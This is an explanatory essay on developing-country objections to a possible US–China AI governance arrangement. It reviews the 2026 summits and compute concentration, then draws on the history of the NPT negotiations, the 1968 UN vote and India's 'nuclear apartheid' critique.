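# Global South objections to a US–China AI condominium

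## What a US–China AI condominium would be, and how far the two have got

A US–China AI condominium is an arrangement, so far hypothetical, in which the United States and China would together make the rules for the most capable AI systems and then invite other countries to accept them. In international law, a condominium is a territory that two states govern jointly. Britain and France governed the New Hebrides (now Vanuatu) this way from 1906 until 1980, under an agreement that the islanders had no part in making. Cold War critics also used the word for deals that Washington and Moscow made without consulting the other countries affected.

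No US–China AI treaty exists, and nothing the two governments published in 2026 commits them to write one. The prospect still worries people in the Global South, a loose name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. Many of those countries remember the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which the United States and the Soviet Union largely drafted and which let both keep their nuclear weapons.

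An AI condominium would probably come about in a similar way. Washington and Beijing would first agree on a text, which might include a training cap, a legal limit on the computing power ("compute") that anyone may use to train one model. They would then open the text to accession, the legal term for joining a treaty that others have already negotiated. Other states could choose whether to accede, but by then they would usually have lost the chance to shape the terms.

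At the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, Dario Amodei, who heads the American AI company Anthropic, described an alternative to a condominium (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). He would start with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then add ways for governments to check each other's commitments, and finally a global alert system. This plan would involve every country early and ask little of them at first, whereas a condominium might ask a great deal from the first day, with only two governments deciding the terms.

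### Why a text between two states looks possible

The case for starting with the United States and China rests on their dominance of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* charts the estimated compute behind the models in a database kept by the research group Epoch AI. As of August 2026, the two countries accounted for nearly all of it. The chart covers only the models in that database and divides multinational projects among the countries involved, so it is a better guide to who trains the largest models today than to what any one country could do if it tried.

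American organisations produced 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese organisations produced 30, according to United Nations University. In March 2026 the best American model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026).

The United States is far ahead of China in AI hardware. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the world's AI chips have the combined computing power of 17.1 million H100s (an Nvidia chip used as a common unit). It also reports that the United States hosts 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country. Epoch AI calculates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce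 less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia, an American firm, in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory.

A limit agreed between the US and China would cover most of the activity it was meant to restrict, which is the practical attraction of a condominium. But the two might find it hard to agree on a number, because a limit on compute would affect the US, which has more chips, differently from China, which gets similar results with less compute.

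The US and China could not enforce the rule alone either. One Taiwanese company fabricates most of the chips in American data centres. Epoch AI found trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips being smuggled into China through Malaysia, and Chinese firms already rent computing power in data centres abroad. Washington and Beijing would need other states to sign, which gives those states bargaining power.

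### Beijing, May 2026

Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first visit by an American president in nine years. He said in an interview afterwards that the two sides had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails" to keep AI safe. Siddharth Yadav and Elizabeth Heyes of ORF Middle East, an offshoot of an Indian think tank, quote this alongside US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's remark that the United States could hold AI talks with China because "we are in the lead."

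Yadav and Heyes take this to mean that the talks will change character whenever the lead changes. The remark also matters to countries outside the talks, since a government that talks because it is ahead has little reason to sign anything that would end its lead. But Bessent was explaining a willingness to talk, not describing a treaty, so the remark is evidence only of attitude.

On the American side, the guardrails were only a spoken remark. The official fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers Boeing aircraft, beef, rare earths and two new boards for trade and investment, but does not mention AI. The Chinese government went a little further. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, told reporters on 19 May that the two heads of state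 had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Guo called the countries "two leading AI powers" that needed to work together on governing the technology.

The mismatch extended beyond AI. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts of the whole summit and found that both claimed "stability" but meant different things by it.

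### Washington, September 2026

The United States and China held their first AI talks under the Trump administration in September, when Bessent met the Chinese Vice Premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Bessent said the United States had proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. But on 22 September Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, shortly before Xi Jinping arrived at the White House, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Within hours Xi, standing beside Trump, called for AI to stay "always under human control", which seems to differ from the position Trump had described.

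Each government published its own list of outcomes from the summit. Item seven in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) sets up a bilateral channel for AI incidents and a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the American list has the same two items but calls the forum the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". The White House said that both sides had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout.

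These two parallel entries are the firmest thing the governments produced all year, but they do not limit any model and contain nothing that a third state could join. Berkowitz adds that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

A line of communication between Washington and Beijing does not directly harm other countries, but it leaves them out. If an AI system built in California or Hangzhou caused trouble in Kenya, the September texts would give Washington and Beijing a way to discuss it and Nairobi nothing. Amodei's global alert system, proposed the same week, would at least have included every country.

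### Shenzhen, November 2026

The leaders met again on 19 November, alongside a summit of Asia-Pacific economies in Shenzhen. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese firms rent.

China's written account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. It records no agreement on AI. Xinhua's longer Chinese-language account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), adds that Trump wanted more cooperation in farm products, energy and "super intelligence". It also reports Trump as saying that both countries are very strong and should jointly lead and promote world peace and stability, a remark the English version omits.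 This is about as near as either leader came in 2026 to the language of a condominium, but it is a Chinese paraphrase of Trump and concerns peace in general.

The most striking claim from Shenzhen came from Bessent, who told CNBC on 20 November that the leaders had agreed "humans should always be involved" in military decisions that AI makes (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither of Xinhua's accounts mentions this. A week later, neither side had explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

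Reports of wider "minimum guardrails" are even less reliable. The phrase comes from BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a brief news digest that gives no details of the guardrails. On the same day, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation. Both reports may be accurate, since a president can favour a vague minimum and oppose rules in general, but they are not good grounds for treating Shenzhen as the start of a treaty. The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

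### The objectors, and the charge of lock-in

Four groups of objectors matter most.

- The G77 and China is the negotiating group of more than 130 developing countries at the UN. It wants the UN to be the place where AI rules are made, and it issues its statements jointly with China, one of the two suspected rule-makers.
- The African Union, with 55 member states, cares above all about getting infrastructure, data and skills that most of its members lack.
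- India never joined the NPT, has a large technology industry of its own and would like a seat among those who write the rules.
- Civil society networks, meaning coalitions of campaigners and researchers, distrust the companies that build AI at least as much as the governments that might regulate them.

Developing countries have different interests in a condominium. For a government with no prospect of training a frontier model, the price of using someone else's may matter far more than any cap. India might want the cap lifted, or might settle for being counted among the privileged countries. Yadav and Heyes write of a "third pole" that India and the Gulf states could build, but this would do little for Malawi. Several developing countries have also joined an AI organisation that China launched in July 2026, which partly aligns them with a government that might help draft the condominium.

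The objectors share a suspicion of lock-in, meaning a rule that stops latecomers from catching up while the leaders keep what they have. This can happen even under a rule that treats everyone alike. Suppose the leaders have already trained models with 100 units of compute, a developing country's largest training run used 1 unit, and a new treaty forbids any run above 10. The developing country could still increase its training compute tenfold, but the leaders would keep using their 100-unit models, and nobody else could build one for as long as the treaty lasted.

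A cap of 200 units would largely remove the problem, because the latecomer could then catch up if it found the money and the chips. The charge therefore depends mainly on where the cap is set and whether the leaders may keep what they built before it took effect.

Supporters of a strict cap can reasonably reply that a country that could never have afforded a 100-unit model gives up little, and gains as much safety as anyone if such models are dangerous. How persuasive this is depends on how likely one thinks the danger is, whether the country will still be unable to afford such a model in twenty years, and whether one trusts the leaders with the models they keep.

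Companies face the same suspicion. Roytburg observes that a few rich firms could most easily meet the testing and verification requirements that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI proposed to the Security Council. Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, which hosts open models, told the same meeting that the bigger risk was control of AI by just a few companies and countries.

### Three kinds of evidence

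No treaty creates a US–China AI condominium, so nobody has objected to such a treaty. Claims about what the Global South would say rest on three kinds of evidence, which writers on the subject often fail to distinguish.

General statements on AI are what governments have said, usually at the UN, about the technology and who should govern it. For example, Pakistan told the Security Council in September 2026 that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology." This is the lock-in charge, but Pakistan did not mention a US–China treaty. Roytburg reads the line as a thinly veiled criticism of American limits on chip exports, or of rules that would favour a few top models over open ones. A general statement like this shows what a government fears, but not how it would vote on a particular text, especially one that came with money or chips.

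Yadav and Heyes come closer to the question, using the phrase "AI duopoly" in writing about the Beijing summit, but they are two researchers at a think tank and their views don't commit any government. Their complaint in May 2026 was that the two leaders had made a commercial deal but agreed no rules, putting off the hard questions about governing AI so that the world's rules will be set by default. They were also troubled by reports that Washington had cleared sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to about ten Chinese firms, because India, the Gulf states and several Southeast Asian economies had planned on the assumption that America would keep such chips from China.

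Inference from older treaties fills the gap left by the other evidence. The argument is roughly that developing countries resented a similar bargain once, so they would resent a similar AI treaty. But an AI treaty might be built differently, and governments may have changed their views since the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) was signed in 1968. Older treaties do offer a full record of drafts, votes, objections and decades of consequences, and the NPT is the closest match.

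## How two nuclear powers drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1965–1968

The Non-Proliferation Treaty came out of the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, which met in Geneva under permanent American and Soviet co-chairmen. Five of its members came from NATO and five from the Warsaw Pact, though France refused to take its seat. The other eight belonged to neither alliance: Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (Egypt). These eight were the closest the negotiation had to a Global South bloc, though Sweden was a rich European country and most of Africa and Asia had no seat.

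The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 2028, *Non-proliferation of nuclear weapons* (1966), on 19 November 1965, before Washington and Moscow had a common text. It set five principles for the treaty, which should have no loopholes, embody "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear powers, and be a step towards disarmament, particularly nuclear disarmament. The treaty should also contain workable provisions to make it effective and leave groups of states free to keep nuclear weapons out of their regions. Delegates were still citing the demand for balance in 1968.

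The United States submitted a draft treaty on 17 August 1965, and the Soviet Union followed on 24 September, according to a document in the Wilson Center's digital archive. They disagreed mainly over whether West Germany could have any share in NATO's nuclear weapons. Moscow wanted the treaty to rule this out, while Washington wanted to leave some kind of sharing open. On 19 August 1966, the eight non-aligned members of the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee sent the committee a joint memorandum on non-proliferation, according to United Nations records. But the deadlock broke only when the two powers began to settle the German question between themselves that autumn.

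### The identical drafts of August 1967

The fullest account of the bargaining is the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's history, which the U.S. State Department (2018) declassified half a century later. It is written from the American side, and most of the Soviet positions in it come from American telegrams.

In the spring of 1967, before the committee had a joint text, American negotiators took their draft to the NATO governments and Japan. West Germany sent back a long list of changes. The Americans accepted a few but did not always want to propose them themselves. They were willing to strengthen the wording on peaceful uses of nuclear energy, for example, but preferred to leave that to "nonaligned initiative at a later stage." The Germans complained about this. At least one of the changes that Mexico later won was therefore one Washington had already decided it could accept.

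On 24 August 1967 the two co-chairmen submitted separate but identical drafts. The U.S. State Department's *Aide Memoire on the Draft Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1967), sent to American embassies that day, contains the full text. Under Article I, nuclear-weapon states would promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them. Under Article II, all other states would promise not to receive or make them. The draft defined a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which permanently limited the category to five countries (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China). Article III, on inspections, was blank except for its title.

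In *Statement by the President on the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee's Draft Treaty*, President Lyndon Johnson (1967) admitted the inequality but said the issue was whether nations would stop a bad situation from getting worse, "not whether some have nuclear weapons while others do not."

All members of the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament welcomed the draft, according to the United Nations' *Disarmament and Related Matters*, but only Canada, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and Poland supported it without reservations. Even Mexico, which told the committee of its "deep satisfaction", wanted much of it rewritten.

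### What other states changed

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that civil nuclear material is not used in weapons, printed the final treaty in 1968. The table compares it with the August 1967 draft.

| Subject and final article | August 1967 draft | Final text | Who pressed for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful use (IV) | A right to nuclear energy and to exchange information | Adds equipment and materials, and a duty on states that can help to cooperate in doing so | Mexico, with support from Nigeria and Italy |
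| Peaceful explosions (V) | A statement of intention in the preamble | An article promising non-nuclear parties the benefits at low cost | Mexico |
| Disarmament (VI) | Statements of intention in the preamble | An article obliging all parties to negotiate in good faith | Mexico, then Sweden |
| Regional nuclear-free zones (VII) | A paragraph in the preamble | Almost the same words as an article | Mexico |
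| Review conferences (VIII) | One, after five years | More at five-year intervals if a majority asks, covering the preamble too | Japan, Sweden and Britain |
| Amendments (VIII) | Bind every party once enough have ratified | Bind only the parties that ratify them | West Germany, Japan and Romania |
| Duration (X) | Unlimited | A conference after 25 years decides by majority how long to extend | Italy and West Germany |

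Mexico had pushed for the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which keeps nuclear weapons out of Latin America, and on 19 September of that year it proposed the amendments that account for four of the seven rows. The co-chairmen readily accepted the one on regional zones, since it required nothing of them. The others went through several rounds of private redrafting, which the U.S. State Department history records almost word by word.

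On peaceful use, Mexico wanted states with nuclear technology to have "the duty to contribute" to its development elsewhere. The American delegation feared an open-ended obligation, and Adrian Fisher, one of the American negotiators, found that the Soviet co-chairman, Alexei Roshchin, agreed. They settled on "cooperate in contributing". The two powers improved the wording again in May 1968, during the debate in New York, by adding equipment and materials to the information that parties would exchange. They also inserted "due consideration for the needs of the developing areas of the world", the only place in the treaty's articles that mentions developing countries as such.

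Article V covered the use of nuclear explosions for civil engineering, such as digging canals and harbours, an idea since abandoned. Because any device that could dig a canal could also serve as a bomb, the treaty forbade non-nuclear states to build one, and in return the nuclear states would supply the service. Mexico wanted every request to go through an international body. Washington wanted to be able to deal with customers directly, and told its delegation to protect that option without mentioning it in public. The final article allows both. Nobody ever received an explosion under it, so a concession that looked substantial in 1968 had no practical value.

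The disarmament article was the most contentious. Mexico's version would have obliged the nuclear states to negotiate "with all speed and perseverance" on banning all nuclear tests, ending the manufacture of nuclear weapons and destroying the stockpiles. Fisher and Roshchin agreed to name no specific measures. Washington then wanted the parties to negotiate "verifiable agreements", but Moscow rejected the word "verifiable". Samuel De Palma, another American negotiator, suggested dropping "agreements" as well, and the Soviets asked for "measures" in its place. The treaty therefore calls for negotiations on "effective measures", a phrase no non-nuclear state had requested.

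The January 1968 draft contained this version. Sweden then improved it by adding "at an early date" to the clause on ending the arms race and "nuclear" before "disarmament". Washington was pleased with the Swedes' "moderation and reasonableness", and Moscow also agreed to the changes on 10 March, according to the next part of the same U.S. State Department history (2018).

Richer countries, most of them American allies, led the fight over how long the treaty would last and how it could be changed. Italy wanted a renewable term of fifteen years, and in October 1967 it formally proposed a treaty of "X years" that any party could leave at the end of a term. Dean Rusk, the US Secretary of State, thought the Soviets would not accept less than 25. The Soviet text of January 1968 provided for a conference after 25 years, but the Soviets removed two sentences from the American draft that would have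 let each party leave after the conference. Instead, a majority vote would bind every party.

Japan, which had no seat on the committee, wrote to the co-chairmen to ask for a review conference every five years. The Americans liked this as a substitute for a fixed term, but the Soviets did not. At one point Roshchin suggested that more conferences might be acceptable if the nuclear powers could veto them. De Palma replied that this would look like giving with one hand and taking away with the other. The draft of 11 March 1968 included Sweden's formula, under which a majority of parties can call a conference. A British amendment let the conferences examine the aims in the preamble as well as the articles. Parties still hold these conferences, though Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* reports that the 2026 one failed.

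Under the original amendment rule, a majority that included every nuclear-weapon state could have changed the obligations of countries that had voted no. Japan's ambassador in Geneva told the Americans that the Japanese had a historic phobia of "unequal" treaties. Under the final rule, an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it, but each nuclear-weapon state in the treaty can still block any amendment.

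### Inspections, and who had to wait

Article III, which had been left blank, took the longest to settle. The Soviet Union wanted IAEA inspectors in every non-nuclear state. Five of those states, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, already belonged to Euratom, a European organisation with its own inspectors, and did not want it pushed aside. American negotiators spent the autumn of 1967 carrying drafts between Moscow and the NATO allies. The Soviets accepted an American text in January 1968, on the understanding that Euratom could negotiate with the IAEA on its members' behalf.

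The eight non-aligned delegations were still waiting in late November. By then the co-chairmen had agreed on their answers to Mexico and planned to present them on the 30th, but on the 28th Moscow told its delegation to hold them back until Article III was ready. It feared that publishing the changes would bring a new flow of proposals. At an informal meeting on 16 November, the Romanian delegate had complained that there was no dialogue in the committee. After the meeting, a Swedish delegate told the Americans of "deep and growing resentment" among the non-aligned. According to the U.S. State Department history, they feared that the Soviets might try to push a finished treaty through without discussion.

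The inspections were also one-sided, since only non-nuclear states had to accept them. Sweden proposed gradually bringing the nuclear powers' civil reactors under inspection, and India and Burma wanted controls on every country. Canada had also objected to the discrimination, but because the Soviets would not admit inspectors, it said it would reconsider if the United States and Britain volunteered to do so. Both offered to open their civil facilities, with exceptions for national security, but the treaty itself did not require any nuclear-weapon state to admit inspectors.

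### What the non-nuclear states asked for and did not get

No country obtained a disarmament step with a deadline. Romania, a Warsaw Pact member that often opposed Moscow, came closest to asking for one. It proposed that the nuclear powers adopt specific measures as soon as possible to stop making nuclear weapons and reduce their stocks, and that the parties meet to decide what to do if this had not happened within five years. Burma wanted a list of "tangible steps", from a test ban to the destruction of all stockpiles. Brazil wanted the money saved by disarmament to go into a UN fund for developing countries. The co-chairmen refused all of these proposals. They thought the British amendment on review conferences might console those who wanted more, though the Soviets resisted even that for a while.

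The two powers were not solely responsible for the vagueness of Article VI. Harries (2015) argues in *Disarmament as Politics* that the other states valued the security they would gain from non-proliferation too much to make it conditional on specific disarmament measures. If West Germany or a neighbour gave up the bomb, a country was safer whether or not the superpowers disarmed. Harries thinks the same calculation probably still holds. The American record fits Harries's account of the negotiations fairly well, since most governments that complained about the disarmament article in 1967 and 1968 voted for the treaty anyway.

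The treaty's articles also left out a complete ban on nuclear tests. The 1963 test-ban treaty allowed underground tests, and the nuclear powers had disagreed for years about how to police a wider ban. The United States insisted on some on-site inspections, and the Soviet Union rejected any. Sweden argued that seismology had made inspections unnecessary, since the latest methods would mistake an earthquake for a test only once in fifteen years or more. The US government was also less keen on a ban than its public position implied, and by the autumn of 1967 the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Atomic Energy Commission both opposed one. Sweden instead obtained a paragraph in the preamble recalling that the parties to the 1963 treaty had promised to keep negotiating.

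Brazil and India wanted non-nuclear states to be allowed to develop their own peaceful nuclear explosives. Both co-chairmen refused, and many developing countries sided with them on this issue. Sudan's delegate told the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1576th Meeting* (1968) that a country could prepare a weapon under cover of peaceful work and then withdraw from the treaty, so an exception would have left a serious gap.

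Mexico also asked for two non-nuclear states to be added to the treaty's depositaries, the governments that hold the signed texts and receive ratifications. Roshchin was willing, but William Foster, the American co-chairman, worried that India would complain if left out and might have a veto if included. Roshchin then settled for the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain.

### Security Council resolution 255

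Non-nuclear states wanted security guarantees from the nuclear powers if they gave up the bomb. Nigeria proposed an obligation to aid any non-nuclear state threatened or attacked with nuclear weapons. Romania and the United Arab Republic wanted the nuclear powers to promise not to use the weapons against them. The United States held from the start that the matter was too complex for the treaty.

The two powers tried to agree, outside the treaty, on a common promise not to use nuclear weapons against its non-nuclear parties. They failed because they disagreed over West Germany, which had American nuclear weapons on its soil. The Soviet formula, proposed by Premier Alexei Kosygin, covered only states with no nuclear weapons on their territory. The American one covered any non-nuclear party that was not taking part in an attack with a nuclear power's help, so it would have protected West Germany.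 In February 1968 a Soviet diplomat, Yuli Vorontsov, told the Americans that the Soviet military would never accept that, and asked how they would feel about a similar promise to Cuba if it had Soviet missiles. According to the U.S. State Department history, Washington decided that no formula was better than two different ones.

The Security Council adopted what remained as resolution 255 on 19 June 1968, by ten votes to none with five abstentions. It recognised that nuclear aggression against a non-nuclear state, or the threat of it, would require immediate action by the Council, above all by its nuclear-armed permanent members. It welcomed the intention of certain states to help a treaty party that became a victim, and reaffirmed the right of self-defence. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain made matching declarations. The Soviets had wanted to say that no nuclear aggressor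 would go unpunished, as India had insisted. The Americans thought this was propaganda, and the two sides compromised on a warning that an aggressor's actions "are to be countered".

These assurances added little to the UN Charter, and a permanent member could veto any action against itself. The government in Taipei then held China's seat, so the only nuclear power without a veto was the People's Republic, which had tested its first bomb in 1964. The promise was therefore worth most to countries that feared Beijing, most obviously India, which abstained. When the three governments first showed the draft in Geneva, a Swedish delegate said that the mountain had laboured and brought forth a mouse. Sudan's delegate was more forgiving, arguing that doubts about the Council's ability to protect anyone were criticisms of the United Nations itself, which no treaty clause would repair, and that the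 choice was therefore between some assurance and none.

### Where the two powers gave way

The United States and the Soviet Union wrote the NPT. Other governments then changed its duration, its review and amendment procedures, its promises on civil technology, and whether disarmament appeared in its binding articles. They did not change who counted as a nuclear-weapon state, what those states could keep, or who had to accept inspectors. The United Arab Republic tried to tighten Articles I and II, which the two powers had fought over longest. The Soviets were willing to accept its wording, but the Americans "recoiled" from reopening the articles, and the attempt failed.

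Disagreement between the United States and the Soviet Union gave other countries some room to influence the treaty. The United States backed Japan's proposal for review conferences against Soviet opposition. It was also willing to consider Italy's proposal for a limited term, though the Soviets at first were unwilling. But disagreement could also keep a provision out of the treaty, as it did with the promise not to use nuclear weapons.

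The other source of influence was the ability to spoil the treaty. Roshchin told Foster that West Germany's adherence was essential, and West Germany got months of consultation. In December 1967 Henry Owen, who ran policy planning at the State Department, advised Rusk that meeting India's objections might take as long as meeting Germany's had. Owen did not think Indian abstention would be fatal and suggested accepting it gracefully. Foster agreed that the treaty should not wait for India. If Washington and Beijing drafted an AI agreement, they would probably likewise hear countries that make chips or host large data centres before countries that do neither, and they might note but not address the objections of a country whose refusal seemed tolerable.

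### The vote of June 1968

The Geneva committee never endorsed the treaty. The co-chairmen tried to put the draft in the body of the committee's March 1968 report to the General Assembly, but other delegations objected, so the draft became an annex.

Pakistan had started a movement for a conference of non-nuclear states, and a majority in the Assembly wanted one. Washington and Moscow feared that it would produce demands they could not accept. Unable to stop it, they agreed to support it if it met in August, after the Assembly had dealt with the treaty. In the meantime both lobbied governments to vote for the treaty. By mid-April American officials counted 22 governments in favour and 26 probably in favour, with most Latin American and African states non-committal.

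The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, debated the text for more than five weeks and heard over seventy delegations. The sponsors of the resolution softened its verb from "endorses" to "commends", which Finland's delegate explained was the wording the Assembly had used for the Outer Space Treaty. *Report of the Representative of Mexico, Ambassador Alfonso García Robles* (1968) describes Mexico's efforts to gather Latin American support for the treaty, which Mexico saw as a means to complete disarmament and not as a goal in itself.

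The committee approved the resolution on 10 June by 92 votes to 4, with 22 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 12 June as resolution 2373, by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. The UN General Assembly's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1968) records each country's vote.

- Against: Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia.
- Abstaining, in Asia and Latin America: India, Burma, Saudi Arabia, Brazil and Argentina.
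- Abstaining, in Europe: France, Spain and Portugal.
- Abstaining, in Africa: Algeria, Mauritania, Mali, Niger, Guinea, Sierra Leone, Gabon, Congo (Brazzaville), the Central African Republic, Uganda, Rwanda, Burundi and Malawi.

Most developing countries voted for the NPT in the 1968 UN vote, but the states that abstained or voted against it also came mainly from the Global South, above all from Africa, where 24 states voted in favour, 13 abstained and two were opposed. Of the eight non-aligned members of the Geneva committee, Ethiopia, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic voted for the treaty. Brazil, Burma and India, the three whose proposals the co-chairmen had dismissed almost entirely, abstained. Taipei cast the "yes" vote recorded for China. Beijing, then outside the UN, had denounced the draft as American-Soviet collusion.

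Not every country that voted in favour fully approved of the treaty. Sudan co-sponsored the resolution, but its delegate told the UN General Assembly's First Committee that Sudan would have preferred limits on the production of nuclear weapons and a declaration that nobody would use them against a non-nuclear country. Sudan backed the treaty because seven more countries could soon build a bomb, and because "if we delay its adoption, we may have nothing at all." After the treaty's adoption, another delegate complained to the committee that negotiators in Geneva had worked quickly only when the aim was "disarming nations which were already disarmed."

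The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force in 1970. Every state that abstained in 1968 except India eventually joined, including Brazil.

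## India's charge of nuclear apartheid, and the replies

India explained its objections long before it abstained. On 28 September 1967, five weeks after the two powers put forward their identical drafts, India's delegate in Geneva, V. C. Trivedi, went through the text article by article. His speech, recorded in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-Fourth Meeting* (1967), did not use the word "apartheid", but it contained most of what Indian governments later meant by it.

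Trivedi first argued that a treaty aimed only at newcomers would fail because it ignored why nuclear weapons spread. British and French diplomats had warned in the 1950s that more countries would build the bomb unless those that had it stopped making more, and the French test in 1960 and the Chinese test in 1964 had proved them right. The Chinese test mattered especially to India, which had lost a border war to China in 1962. According to *NPT@50*, published by the Indian defence think tank IDSA, India had mostly sought one comprehensive disarmament agreement until that test approached, when Trivedi began to press for measures against making, acquiring or receiving the weapons.

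Trivedi saw no balance between the preamble's hopes for disarmament and the binding ban on countries without nuclear weapons, calling the two "a platitude on the one hand and a prohibition on the other." He expected inspections to fall only on those countries, although he thought the armed ones deserved more suspicion. He also thought the ban on nuclear explosives for civil engineering would deny them peaceful technology and give the nuclear powers a commercial monopoly.

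Trivedi's counter-proposal was fairly modest. Every party would promise to make no more nuclear weapons, but the United States and the Soviet Union could keep the thousands they already had. India would accept inspections as strict as those the nuclear powers accepted for themselves. Trivedi would have liked a disarmament programme with specific steps, but he conceded that the powers would refuse one and asked instead for an article affirming their resolve to disarm, linked to the review conference. India got roughly that article in Article VI, but it never got the freeze on production, which would have required the nuclear powers to give something up.

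### Singh's version of the charge

In May 1998 India exploded five nuclear devices in three days. Jaswant Singh, then senior adviser on defence and foreign affairs to Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee, defended the tests in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh 1998), published in the American journal *Foreign Affairs*. He recalled that India had proposed a ban on testing in 1954, a nuclear freeze in 1982 and the phased elimination of nuclear weapons in 1988, and that the nuclear powers had rejected most of its initiatives. He argued that India had gained nothing from its restraint and that its neighbourhood had become more dangerous.

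Singh used the phrase "a sort of international nuclear apartheid" mainly to describe who had nuclear protection. He treated North America, Europe and Russia as one security club with four nuclear powers, and placed Latin America, Japan, South Korea and Australasia under the American nuclear umbrella. He concluded that only Africa and southern Asia had no protector. If deterrence worked in the West, he asked, "by what reasoning will it not work in India?"

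His map is too simple. Latin American governments signed a treaty in 1967 to keep nuclear weapons out of their region, and African governments did the same in 1996, so many countries had chosen to do without the bomb and saw this as a gain. But India had a nuclear-armed rival on its border and no security guarantee beyond the weak one in Security Council resolution 255.

### Unequal duties and the cut-off date

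Nobody disputes that the treaty imposes unequal duties on weapons and inspections, but Trivedi thought the inequality was dangerous as well as unfair. He told the committee that the real loophole was that a nuclear power could pass weapons or know-how to another country without anyone checking, and he named China as the power that worried him. American officials later concluded that, well after Trivedi's warning, China had helped Pakistan build its bomb. Singh called this a flagrant violation of the treaty, which is only partly right because China gave much of the help before it joined in 1992.

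The complaint about the date is weaker. Singh wrote that the regime "arbitrarily divided" the haves from the have-nots, but the cut-off of 1 January 1967 reflected which states had tested a bomb by then, and India had not. A cut-off three years earlier would have excluded China, so nobody moved the date to keep India out.

The main difficulty is that the Non-Proliferation Treaty's cutoff date is fixed. The treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that tested before 1967, so India's first test, in 1974, did not change its legal status. India could join only by giving up its weapons, as South Africa did in 1991 after dismantling the six bombs that the apartheid government had built. Any of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states could block an amendment to the definition. A cap on AI training that exempted existing models would have the same structure.

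The comparison with apartheid fails on consent. The South African state classified people by race and gave them no way to opt out, whereas governments choose to join the NPT and may leave on three months' notice. Joining has been less voluntary than that suggests, though, because suppliers of reactors and fuel came to demand something close to membership.

### The 1974 test and the denial of civilian technology

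India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied in the 1950s for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States. India called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. Joseph Nye, a political scientist who ran non-proliferation policy in the Carter administration, said in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Joseph Nye, 1987* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1987) that American officials had told India beforehand that they would regard an explosion using American materials as a breach of the supply agreement. He said India disagreed, and that the wording was so loose that each government could read it as it liked.

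The test damaged Trivedi's argument about peaceful explosives and confirmed Sudan's 1968 warning, since the device was physically a bomb. Raja Ramanna, who had led the work, acknowledged this in 1997.

Canada cut off nuclear cooperation, and the main exporting countries began meeting in London to agree on what they would sell and on what terms. These meetings became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Nye, who led the American delegation in 1977, said the aim was to stop exporters from winning contracts by selling the most dangerous equipment. Fifteen countries settled on guidelines that September. In 1992 the group agreed to make no new sales of nuclear technology to any country, apart from the five recognized nuclear-weapon states, that did not open all its nuclear facilities to inspectors. India refused, so the rule shut it out of most of the world's nuclear trade.

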